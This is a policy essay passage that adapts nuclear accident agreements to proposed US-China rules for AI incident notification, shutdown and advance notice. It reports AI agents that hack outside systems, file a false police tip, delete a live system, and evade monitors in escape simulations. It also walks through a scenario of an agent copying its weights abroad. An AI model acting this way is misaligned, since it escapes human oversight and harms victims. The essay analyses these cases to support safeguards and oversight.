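The accident also led to a treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, adopted it in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. If an accident releases radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country, the state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, nature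 and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident, and follow up with information that helps others limit the harm.

This test, like the one in the French letters of 1976, is easier to apply than the 1971 agreement's risk-of-war test. The duty also covers accidents at facilities run by companies under a state's jurisdiction, which would matter for AI. The convention makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and the five states with recognized nuclear arsenals declared that they would report them.

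An earlier Soviet accident shows how long a government can stay silent when little contamination crosses its border. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, contaminating a large area and forcing thousands of people from their homes. Most of the contamination stayed inside the Soviet Union. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev brought the disaster to wide attention in the West in 1976, but Moscow did not officially confirm it until 1989.

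But detecting an accident does not force a government to admit it. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe picked up a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance from nuclear fuel processing. French and German scientists traced it to the region around the southern Urals, and suspicion fell on Mayak. Russia belonged to the convention but denied an accident there. Few specialists believed the denial, but Russia could tolerate their disbelief because the levels over Europe were harmless.

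Most AI incidents so far have been more like the 1957 explosion than like Chernobyl, since almost nothing reached an outsider's instruments. Some, like the Medicare intrusion, do cross borders and leave traces on foreign computers, but these traces are much harder to interpret than fallout. Swedish scientists could tell a reactor accident from a bomb test by the substances in the air. An AI agent attacking from rented servers can look like any other hacker, and even an investigator who recognizes it as an AI agent may not know who runs it.

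### Other ways of finding out

The victim's own records are the best substitute for a satellite, because the victim can check them without asking anyone. This works only if the AI system interacts with the victim's computers and somebody is paying attention. Hugging Face met both conditions, but the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files for more than eleven weeks without realizing what it was. There is no victim to keep a record if an agent does its damage entirely inside its developer's systems, or if a model is still being trained to do something dangerous.

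Cloud companies know who rents their computers, for how long and roughly how much computing power each customer uses. Their records could help investigators trace an attack to an account. But a foreign government usually needs the provider's cooperation or a court order to see those records, and a developer with its own data centers may have no outside provider.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, so that inspectors could later check whether a developer had broken agreed rules on large training runs. These snapshots might reveal an unannounced training run, the nearest AI equivalent of an unannounced missile test. They would not have helped detect an agent breaking into a statistics portal, because weights show which model was on the chip but little about what it did.

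Evaluators working inside the companies get closer to the evidence. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for METR to review the company's incidents independently. While preparing the transcripts for that review, before METR had started reading, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organizations work inside the company, and kept the right to redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

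These evaluators make it harder for a company to hide an incident from the public, and so from Beijing. But China had no say in choosing them, and a Chinese official may wonder what a redaction covers. An American official would have even more doubts about an evaluator inside a Chinese laboratory, because the Chinese government could order the evaluator to keep quiet. The British institute is a better precedent in one respect, because a foreign government's staff tested an American model and published what went wrong. They could do so because Britain and the United States are close allies.

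Evaluators and company staff both need to tell from the records what a model was doing, and this is becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In simulations where the institute told models to escape, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. A company could therefore keep complete logs, search them in good faith and still miss an incident.

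Whistleblowers and leakers can reveal an incident without technical access. Four people revealed the false report on the Chinese ship by talking to CNN. No evaluator at an AI company would have seen the mistake, because it happened inside the military. But the four spoke months after the event. People usually leak because they think something is wrong at home, and a foreign government cannot make them come forward sooner.

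The remaining option is espionage. Intelligence agencies can recruit an employee or break into a company's network, and they may learn of an incident before the company is ready to disclose it. But raising the incident with the other government could expose how they learned of it. If Chinese officials asked Washington about an incident that only OpenAI's internal records could have revealed, they would be admitting that they had a source inside OpenAI. An intrusion meant to read a developer's logs would also look much like an attempt to steal its model weights. Satellites caused fewer such problems, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in the ABM Treaty not to interfere with each other's means of verification.

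### What a company's own report is worth

Without the companies' own reports, the Medicare intrusion, the false police tip and Anthropic's January intrusion might never have come out in 2026. This is some evidence against the view that a notification duty is pointless for AI because governments will hide any incident they can and cannot prove that their reports are true.

The companies had mixed motives for disclosing incidents. Hugging Face had already made its case public, regulators and journalists were watching, and outside evaluators were coming in. A company in that position may expect an incident to come out eventually and prefer to announce it first. Governments dealing with a rival would feel less of this pressure. Still, Anthropic chose to disclose a spam-filtered web form that nobody outside the company had noticed, and drew considerable criticism for doing so.

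The recipient of an incident report can often check it, even if they had no realistic chance of detecting the incident unaided. Services Australia missed the intrusion for almost three months but confirmed the weakness within a few days of its staff reading OpenAI's email. Philadelphia police found the false tip as soon as they knew to look for it. A notice that specifies a date, a system and an account to examine is therefore much more useful than a general assurance that something went wrong and is now under control.

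Self-reports can also contain information that outside instruments would not provide. Swedish scientists could work out that a reactor was burning, but they needed Soviet engineers to tell them how much fuel was left in it. After an AI incident, the victim will want to know whether the agent is still running, what it was trying to do and whom else it has reached. Only the operator is likely to know, and it may need several attempts to get the answers right, as OpenAI did.

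Denials are much harder to check than admissions. Suppose that on 17 July an American official had asked OpenAI whether its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not yet know of the attack and could honestly have denied it. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Washington had passed that denial on to Beijing, Chinese officials would have learned three or four days later that it was false, and they might not have believed it was an honest mistake.

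## Safeguards and the duty to stop a runaway AI system

When OpenAI learned in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it still had to make sure they had stopped. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement commits each side to safeguards against accidents, and Article 2 gives the owner of a stray weapon the duty to render it harmless. The commitment to safeguards carries over to AI fairly easily, though the safeguards themselves are weaker. The duty to render a stray system harmless is much harder to carry over, because an AI system may end up running on computers that its owner does not control.

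### Nuclear safeguards and their AI counterparts

*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) describes the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a way to separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it. Someone who steals a locked bomb still needs the unlock code. AI developers can protect model weights by encrypting them, restricting which employees can reach them and limiting how much data can leave the network. But a thief who gets a readable copy can run it without an unlock code, and can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. These measures work more like the fence around a weapons depot than the lock inside the bomb. The theft of weights can also be harder to notice than the theft of a bomb, because copying them leaves the original in place.

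Requiring a person to approve an AI system's consequential actions resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which works partly because people very rarely arm the weapons. An AI agent may take thousands of steps in a day, and having a person approve each one would defeat most of the purpose of using it. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and they will miss some. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip by filling in a web form, an action few developers would have thought to list. The second person also has to be able to recognize a mistake, which is hard when an agent has written a long program overnight. A second AI model can check the work faster, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first.

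Isolating test systems from the internet is roughly like the Soviet practice of storing warheads away from their missiles. A guard can see whether a warhead is still in its bunker, and moving it takes time. But a test system's isolation can depend on a few network settings, which somebody got wrong in Anthropic's hacking tests. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent might also look for a way out while trying to finish a difficult task.

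Shutdown procedures are the one area where AI developers could do better than nuclear forces. A developer can practise cutting off a model's access, stopping its programs and checking that nothing is still running, and can repeat the drill every month at little cost. No air force can rehearse stopping a live nuclear missile this way. However, a drill only covers the machines the developer knows about.

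The nuclear safeguards were imperfect. Frankel notes that the United States fitted locks to its overseas weapons only after its arsenal had grown to 20,000, and that in 1990 thousands of weapons on American naval vessels still had none. The navy relied on human procedures instead. Frankel's explanation is that people who introduce a new technology always worry about its performance before its safety, as they did with steam engines and aircraft.

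### What developers have promised

Many leading AI companies have frontier safety policies that describe how they will test a model for dangerous abilities and what precautions they will take if it has them. Governments have begun to require such policies or ask for something similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules in China, the European Union and the American states. The table adds the White House accord of September 2026.

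| Rules | Legal force | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developer's control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law signed in December 2025 | Publish and implement a similar framework |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Define tiers of risk, at least one of them beyond what current models can do |
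| White House accord | Voluntary | Set up internal controls and a team to check them, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding since August 2023 | Register models that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment before release |
| China's emergency response guidelines for generative AI | Guidance, issued in September 2025 | Prepare for emergencies, monitor for them, respond and recover, using four levels of severity |

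Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a "super intelligence" safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. One clause calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

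The accord gave no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to some (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

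Like Article 1, the accord leaves much to the judgment of those making the promise. But it does provide for an outside auditor to check the safeguards, an arrangement that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted in 1971. The auditor will work for the company, though, and neither the accord nor the other rules in the table give a rival government the right to see the results.

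Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also voluntarily pledged in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use, and five more signed an updated version the following July. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. The emergency guidelines go further than most by recommending automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs and by covering AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

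An AI version of Article 1 could be very short, with each government promising to maintain rules of this kind and improve them as it saw fit. Neither side would give up much by making this promise, and neither would learn from it whether the rules worked. But American and Chinese officials can at least read many of each other's rules and company policies, whereas American and Soviet officials had to guess at each other's weapon locks and launch procedures.

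Most of this effort goes into prevention. China's emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and Zhang and colleagues find that frontier safety policies fit the first two phases. They compare their own interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Prioritising prevention is reasonable for a company, but a government facing an AI emergency in another country will want to know what plans exist for responding to it.

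### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Governments can also tell rivals how to build better safeguards. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Knight and Singer, recalls that American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology to prevent unauthorized nuclear use. The National Security Commission on AI cited the same precedent when it considered sharing AI safeguards. Americans had a direct interest in better Soviet safeguards because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission would probably have fired it at the United States.

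Knight and Singer apply this to China, citing US government research in which an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard tricks for getting around safety controls produced harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American ones. Anyone can download such a model and use it against targets in any country, including the United States.

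One objection to sharing a safeguard is that explaining it can help someone defeat it. For example, a company that explains exactly how it catches an agent trying to escape may teach others how to avoid being caught. Another objection is that sharing may strengthen a competitor. A lock did not make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful as well as safer, commercially and perhaps militarily.

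Knight and Singer try to meet these objections by limiting what the two countries would discuss. The countries would share ways of organizing tests, such as how to use other AI models to look for weaknesses, but not the specific tactics that work. They would also discuss tools outside the model, including content filters and limits on what an agent may do. Anything that required access to a model's inner workings would be off-limits.

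This division is sensible but less clear in practice. A filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon has to encode some description of dangerous requests, which its builders learned from the tactics Knight and Singer want to keep secret. General methods for isolating test systems and rehearsing shutdowns seem best to share first. They prevent accidents without making a model much more capable, and advice such as checking network settings gives a competitor little advantage.

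The exchange could also become one-sided. Knight and Singer think China has less capacity to measure catastrophic risks and say it needs to invest more to make cooperation worthwhile. If American experts did most of the teaching, critics in Washington could easily argue for ending the exchange.

### Destroying a missile in flight

In 1990 the United States could not stop a nuclear missile after launching it by mistake, though Article 2 may suggest that a government could. Controllers could destroy test missiles. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III destroyed during test launch* describes one case in which officials sent a destruct command to an unarmed missile over the ocean after it behaved abnormally. But Frankel found that no operational American missile with a nuclear warhead had this equipment. Frankel also searched Air Force and contractors' archives for an official study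 of adding it and found none. There seems to be no public sign that the United States has added such a system since.

The Strategic Air Command did not want a self-destruct mechanism on its missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the command feared the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Power, who ran the command, warned that the mechanism would allow people with inside knowledge to "dud" the weapons.

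Frankel thought engineers could solve this problem. The destruct signal would be a random number matching one stored in the missile. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have much less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A satellite could send the signal with a transmitter of no more than 12 watts. Theft of the codes was a more serious risk, so Frankel suggested splitting each code between several command centers to prevent any single spy from stealing it.

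It was also difficult to convince the other side that a stray warhead had been made harmless. The cheapest method would be to disarm it by radio, but officers in the target country would still see it coming. Frankel therefore wanted an explosion that they could detect. Even a conventional explosion might be a trick, with the warhead flying on behind the debris. A very small nuclear explosion high above the earth would be better proof because it would give off X-rays that satellites could recognize, but it would require deliberately setting off a nuclear weapon.

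Frankel found it remarkable that Washington had signed Article 2 without building a way to destroy a missile after launch. But the article requires a government to try to disarm or destroy the weapon once an accident has happened, and does not clearly oblige it to prepare the means beforehand. This duty has more practical effect for a bomb in a crashed aircraft, which experts can reach, than for a missile that will land within half an hour. An AI agreement that copied the wording could have just as little effect if developers had no tested way to stop their systems.

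### An agent on rented servers in two countries

Researchers have only recently begun to plan in detail for a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites a RAND report on emergency preparedness and a "playbook" from the evaluation company Apollo Research, both published in 2025. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists three tasks for an emergency: find the hardware running the system, keep the system from spreading, and, as a last resort, shut the machines down. The paper describes shutdown as relatively simple if the system is confined to data centers. Shutdown is harder when two countries are involved.

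Suppose an American company is testing an agent on servers it rents in Virginia. Overnight the agent uses stolen login details to take over a customer's account with a cloud provider in Shanghai. By morning it is probing the networks of American and Chinese businesses from both places.

The company's engineers start by revoking the agent's access. The effect depends on what the agent has moved to Shanghai. An agent consists of an AI model and a program that passes it tasks and carries out its instructions. If only the program is in Shanghai, it has to send each question back to the model on the company's servers, and the engineers can cut it off by cancelling one key. The program might still finish any commands it has already received. If the agent has also copied the model weights, it no longer needs anything from the company. The company also can't cancel the stolen login details, because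 they belong to somebody else, who may not yet know about the theft.

The American cloud provider can contain the agent in Virginia because it knows which machines the company rents and can disconnect them from the internet within minutes. It should then save the contents of their disks and memory before switching them off, since these may show where else the agent has been. An engineer who deletes everything at once may destroy the only record of the copy in Shanghai.

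The company cannot shut down the machines in Shanghai itself. It can write to the Chinese provider, but its message may sit in an inbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia. Even if the provider reads the message promptly, it may hesitate to cut off a paying customer at a foreign company's request. The US government has no authority over the provider, and an ordinary request for legal assistance would take far too long.

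At this point the owner needs the other state's help. If American officials broke into the Chinese servers to delete the agent themselves, Chinese defenders would see a second American intrusion and have good reason to think that both were deliberate. A request through an official channel would be much safer, provided that someone in Beijing could order the Shanghai provider to act. China's emergency guidelines may not help much, since they are addressed to companies that offer generative AI services, and the provider in this case has only rented out computers.

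Article 2 does not help here, because it puts the duty to make a weapon safe entirely on the owner. The American company knows how to identify the agent, but only people in China can lawfully switch off the machines running it there. An AI agreement would therefore need the owner's government to promise to stop the system wherever it could and to supply the details needed to find it elsewhere. The other government would need to promise to act on a credible request about machines in its territory. This is a form of joint action, which Kissinger wanted to avoid in 1970, but each government would act only inside its own borders and would not have to punish anyone.

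The request could be short. Chinese technicians would need the account name, the network addresses, the times of the intrusions and a description of how the agent behaves. The company could add digital fingerprints of the agent's files. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file. It lets someone recognize an exact copy without learning what the file contains.

The Americans might still hesitate to send it. If the weights are in Shanghai, they would be telling the Chinese government where to find one of the most valuable files in the United States. Chinese officials could promise to delete it but keep a copy, and nobody in Washington would be able to tell. Soviet leaders similarly feared in 1986 that the United States would raise the wreck of K-219. The company might prefer to say nothing and hope the agent runs out of rented time.

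Keeping quiet would be a poor gamble if the agent was already attacking Chinese businesses, because investigators there might soon trace it to the same machines and find the weights anyway. The temptation is much stronger when the copy is doing no visible harm. A promise to delete foreign weights without examining them might help a little, but only to the extent that the two governments trusted each other.

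Once the machines in both countries are off, the company still has to ask whether there are other copies. Unlike a government that has lost a bomb, it does not know how many it is looking for, because it did not make the copies itself. A frontier model's weights need expensive chips to run, which limits where a copy can work, but the agent could have stored one almost anywhere with enough space for the large files. A stored copy sends no messages and attacks nobody until someone starts it. Searching for the weights' digital fingerprint will not find a copy that the agent has encrypted, since even a small change to a file changes its fingerprint.

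Frankel's X-rays would show that a particular warhead had exploded. Two weeks without an attack by the agent would be encouraging but would prove much less. The company could truthfully report that it had stopped every copy it had found, and it should say which accounts and machines it could not check. A promise to "render harmless" an AI system would have to allow for such a report and require the company to keep searching afterward.

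## Warning of unexplained AI activity and announcing tests in advance

A company that has lost control of an AI agent may not know how many copies exist, and someone else may find one first. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement addresses a similar problem with missiles by requiring the observer to give notice, and Article 4 requires advance notice of some missile launches. Drafters could adapt both articles to AI, but an AI version of Article 3 would need a narrower trigger, and Article 4 suits only some of the activities people have suggested announcing.

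### What an unidentified object would be

Radar operators can compare an object with known satellites and announced launches, which leaves few objects unexplained. Network defenders have no comparable list of expected activity. Thieves and spies constantly try to break into a power company's network, and they do not identify themselves. If "unidentified" meant only that nobody had claimed the activity, the two governments would have to notify each other continually.

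Two narrower kinds of event seem worth reporting. The first is interference with the computers and communications that nuclear warning depends on. Article 3 already covers such interference between Washington and Moscow, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, but China is not a party to the agreement. The second is autonomous activity in a critical network, such as one that runs a power grid, when no operator admits to it and investigators cannot trace it.

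Before defenders can report autonomous activity, they have to suspect that an AI system is behind it. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. The behavioural signs that the specialists considered most reliable were doing far more than a task requires and using a state hacker's skill for a trivial purpose. Round-the-clock activity is a weaker sign because it is easy to mimic.

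The specialists had the most confidence in watching network traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models, which an agent must contact unless it has its own copy of the weights. But Bollinger and colleagues concede that public sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. A duty to notify that applied only after defenders had proved the intruder was an AI system would therefore come too late, so reasonable suspicion should be enough to trigger it.

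### Why the observer may know first

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI did not recognize them from a public announcement, and the two companies found the link only when they compared stolen login credentials. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had to send the credentials, times and network addresses for American developers to check against their records.

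An owner can also overlook problems caused by an agent running where it is supposed to run. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient fix was to delete and rebuild the live system, which took a service down for 13 hours. Nobody had broken in, so a search for an intruder would have found nothing. A foreign customer could have reported the outage but would not have been able to explain it.

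Requiring the observer to warn also helps when the system's owner is unknown or in a third country, as in Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system from a foreign lab. The observer can send a warning without first deciding who is responsible.

### Why governments would resist

The details that help an owner find its agent also show how good the observer's defences are. If China told the United States that an agent had entered a Chinese electricity company on Tuesday night, American officials would learn that China could detect the agent and how long it took to do so. They might also learn of a software flaw that Chinese engineers had not yet fixed at other companies.

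Governments faced a similar problem with radars, but it is worse on computer networks. An attacker that learns what a radar can detect still has to use the missiles it has, while a hacker who learns that a tool no longer works can switch to another within hours. If the unexplained agent belonged to the recipient's own intelligence service, that service would learn from the warning that it needed to change its methods.

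The observer could send the information in two steps. The first notice could give the type of network, the approximate time and what the agent was doing, without naming the company or explaining how anyone had spotted the agent. The observer could supply addresses and credentials later, if the recipient agreed to search for the agent and the observer had closed the gap in its own defences. This would take longer, but governments would often send nothing if they had to reveal everything at once.

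Like the 1976 protocol, an AI agreement should also require an urgent reply to the observer, which is asking mainly because it cannot identify the agent by itself.

### Separating these events from daily intrusions

The American proposal of September 2026 covered AI incidents "that could threaten national security", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Taken literally, that phrase would include much ordinary espionage.

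A numerical threshold would be more definite. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) tests criteria for raising AI incidents internationally on ten cases and compares them with existing rules. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far too late for a warning. European rules for financial companies use lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption. These are easier to measure, but a criminal gang could cause enough disruption to exceed them without any AI agent being out of control.

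Gomez and colleagues also draw on public health rules that require notice of some diseases, such as smallpox, even if there is only one case. Interference with nuclear warning systems belongs on a similar list. For less obvious cases, they would group small incidents that share a cause. This would help with an agent that did a little damage at each of fifty companies, but only if someone had reports from all fifty.

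A trial wording might read:

> 1. Each government shall notify the other immediately if it detects:
>
> (a) signs that an AI system is interfering with missile warning systems, nuclear command systems or the communications they rely on; or
>
> (b) activity in a network that controls electricity, water, payments, telecommunications or hospitals, if the activity appears to come from an AI system acting without a human operator, continues or spreads after defenders try to stop it, and has no source that the government can identify.
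>
> 2. Paragraph 1(b) applies only if the activity could cause serious harm in both countries or lead either government to suspect an attack by the other. Events that appear to share a cause count as one event.
>
> 3. A notice need not explain how the government detected the activity.
>
> 4. The government that receives a notice shall promptly ask AI developers and cloud providers in its territory to look for the source, and shall reply with what they find.

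This wording would exclude most criminal attacks, because a ransom demand shows that people are behind the attack. It would also exclude activity that investigators have traced to a state, as Elmgren and Koh recommend for their channel. None of the 2026 AI incidents described above would clearly have required a notice. Hugging Face does not run one of the listed networks, and the Australian agency did not notice the intrusion into its Medicare portal. The rule would apply too rarely to overwhelm officials, but they would need drills to stay familiar with it.

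The hardest case is an AI agent that the recipient's own government has sent to spy. Paragraph 4 calls for companies to search, so that the government does not have to choose between confessing and lying. The reply could still be misleading, because the companies might truthfully report that they found nothing.

Paragraph 1(a) places a greater demand on governments. If the United States notified China that something had got into American warning computers, it might reveal that those computers were no longer reliable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty in 1971, but there is no public evidence of how they would have behaved when it applied.

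### Compute thresholds in law

Advance notice avoids some of these difficulties because the government or company giving it knows what it is planning, but it still has to know which plans to announce. For AI training, lawmakers have mostly tried to settle this by measuring "compute", the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to requiring launch notices for AI. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report "ongoing or planned" training of powerful models, along with their security measures and safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own thresholds, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

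The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that theoretical maximum, a cluster would reach the training threshold in just under twelve days, so the government would have known about the machines before a company had time to train a model on them. Another clause required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Washington could have learned of some Chinese training runs this way without Beijing's agreement. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

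California's Senate Bill 53, enacted that September, uses the same 10²⁶ figure and counts both a model's original training and later modifications toward it. But it does not require public notice of a training run. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The developer can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger national security or its own cybersecurity. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate a model does not count as release, so a risky test would not trigger the report.

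Other governments have set similar thresholds. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) cites figures of roughly 10²⁶ in South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework, although South Korea also considers a system's abilities and effects on society. The similarity would make a joint definition easier to negotiate. However, California's figure may not last, because Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

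Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poorer guide to danger. Better methods let developers get more ability from the same number of operations, and Bollinger and colleagues note that models increasingly gain ability from the computing they do while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure. From 2027, California's technology department must review its definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

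President Trump's order of June 2026 instead lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models". According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. This discretion is sensible domestically because the director can consider what a model can do, but it would work badly in an agreement with China because Beijing could not tell which American models required a notice.

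### Which AI events resemble a missile launch

Launch notices work because governments schedule missile tests in advance, other countries will see the launches anyway, and an unannounced launch could look like an attack. The AI activities usually proposed for advance notice vary widely in how much they share these features.

| Event | Discrete | Planned | Visible to others | Likely to be misread |
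|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Yes | Yes, for a set period | Yes, within minutes | Yes, as an attack |
| Large training run | Partly; developers pause, restart and add further training | Yes, well ahead | The data center is, but not what it is training | Unlikely in the short term |
| Release of a much stronger model | Yes, unless it comes in stages | Yes, though dates slip | Yes, if the release is public | Seldom |
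| Test with live internet access | Yes | Yes, if the access is deliberate | Only if the system reaches outside computers | Yes, as hacking |
| Fielding of autonomous weapons | Often not; a software update may be enough | Yes, usually in secret | The weapon is, but not how independently it acts | Yes, especially in a crisis |

Autonomous weapons best meet the last criterion, but a military would be reluctant to announce which of its drones can choose targets. Announcing that such drones will operate in a certain area during a certain week would reveal less and be more useful to a nearby ship's captain. The existing defense channels, which Godek and Elmgren would use for military AI, seem right for such notices.

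A few days' warning before a public release could help defenders if the new model was much better at hacking, even though a release is hard to mistake for an attack. The case for warning is stronger when a company plans to publish the model's weights, because it cannot take them back. Washington and Beijing may already have a place to discuss this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that their talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

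### Training runs and risky tests

Announcing a large training run would help competitors by revealing how much computing power a company had gathered and roughly when a stronger model would be ready, which is also when a thief would most want its weights. Notice of a missile test gives away less, because the other country would have seen most of what the notice contains anyway, while competitors might never have learned of the training run.

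One reasonable argument for announcing AI training runs is that a government that hears nothing may assume its rival is further ahead than it is, and cut its own safety work to catch up. But this is an argument about limiting an arms race, and American and Soviet negotiators reached their 1971 accident agreement by separating it from arms limits. A duty to announce training runs would join the two subjects again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a ban on training above one threshold and approval by inspectors above another. It cites the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Seismographs give other countries at least a rough idea of an explosion's size, but no distant instrument can count the operations in a training run.

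Tests with live internet access are a better place to start. The notice could give the test's dates and network addresses, and a contact who can stop the test at once. It would not need to name the model or disclose its size or what the company hoped to learn. A Chinese defender who saw strange traffic from one of those addresses could call the contact before assuming that the US government had ordered an attack.

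A hacker who obtained the list of addresses might try to route an attack through them, and a government could announce a test to disguise a real operation. Defenders should therefore still block threatening traffic from these addresses, just as radar operators keep tracking an announced missile. Announcing a test would not give a government permission to enter anyone's computers.

This duty would also have missed several of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic could not have announced live access in its own hacking tests, because it believed the models were offline. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing research on medical spending, which nobody would have listed as a dangerous test. The British institute, however, could have announced its test of Claude Mythos 5, because it deliberately left the internet connection on.

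A broader rule could cover every major test of a frontier model's hacking skills, whether or not the developer intended to connect the test to the internet. The 1988 launch agreement similarly broadened the notice requirement to cover missiles flying in any direction. Developers run such tests too often to announce each one, but a single notice could cover a week or a month. Isolating the tests properly would still prevent more harm than announcing them.

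The governments would also have to get the notices to the people who watch the networks, many of whom work for companies. Telling only a few officials would repeat the problem with Norway's rocket letter, but sending the addresses to thousands of security teams would make a leak very likely. As a compromise, a national cybersecurity office might keep the list and let defenders check a suspicious address at any hour.

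## Who must report when the source is a company, a thief or a third country

Article 2 of the 1971 agreement assumes that a nuclear weapon belongs to a government and that the government knows this. When K-219 caught fire in 1986, the Soviet navy owned the submarine and Moscow could tell Washington what was on board. Frontier models mostly belong to companies. A model may run on a second company's computers for a customer in another country, and often none of the three has to tell a government when something goes wrong. The understanding reported from 1985 covered incidents involving terrorists and other third parties, which were an exception for nuclear weapons, whereas private control is normal for AI.

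Drafters of an AI agreement could base the duty to report on ownership, territory or knowledge. An ownership rule would put the duty on the state where the developer is based, a territory rule on the state where the computers running the system are, and a knowledge rule on any state that learns of the incident. The table applies each rule to an agreement between the United States and China.

| Case | Which state could know | Which state could act | Ownership rule | Territory rule | Knowledge rule |
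|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's own agent enters Chinese computers | The US, if the company tells it; China, if the victim notices | The US, by ordering the company to stop | US | US, if the agent runs there | Whichever finds out |
| Someone in China misuses an American model | The US, if the company tells it | The US can have the accounts closed; China can arrest the user | US | US for the model, China for the user | Usually the US |
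| A thief runs a stolen American model in China | The US may know of the theft, China of the use | China | US | China | Each, for what it knows |
| Someone in the US runs a published Chinese model | The US, if the host or a victim notices | US | China | US | Usually the US |
| A laboratory in a third country loses control of its system | The third country, and any state with a source there | The third country | Neither | Neither | The US or China, if either finds out |

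### A company's own model

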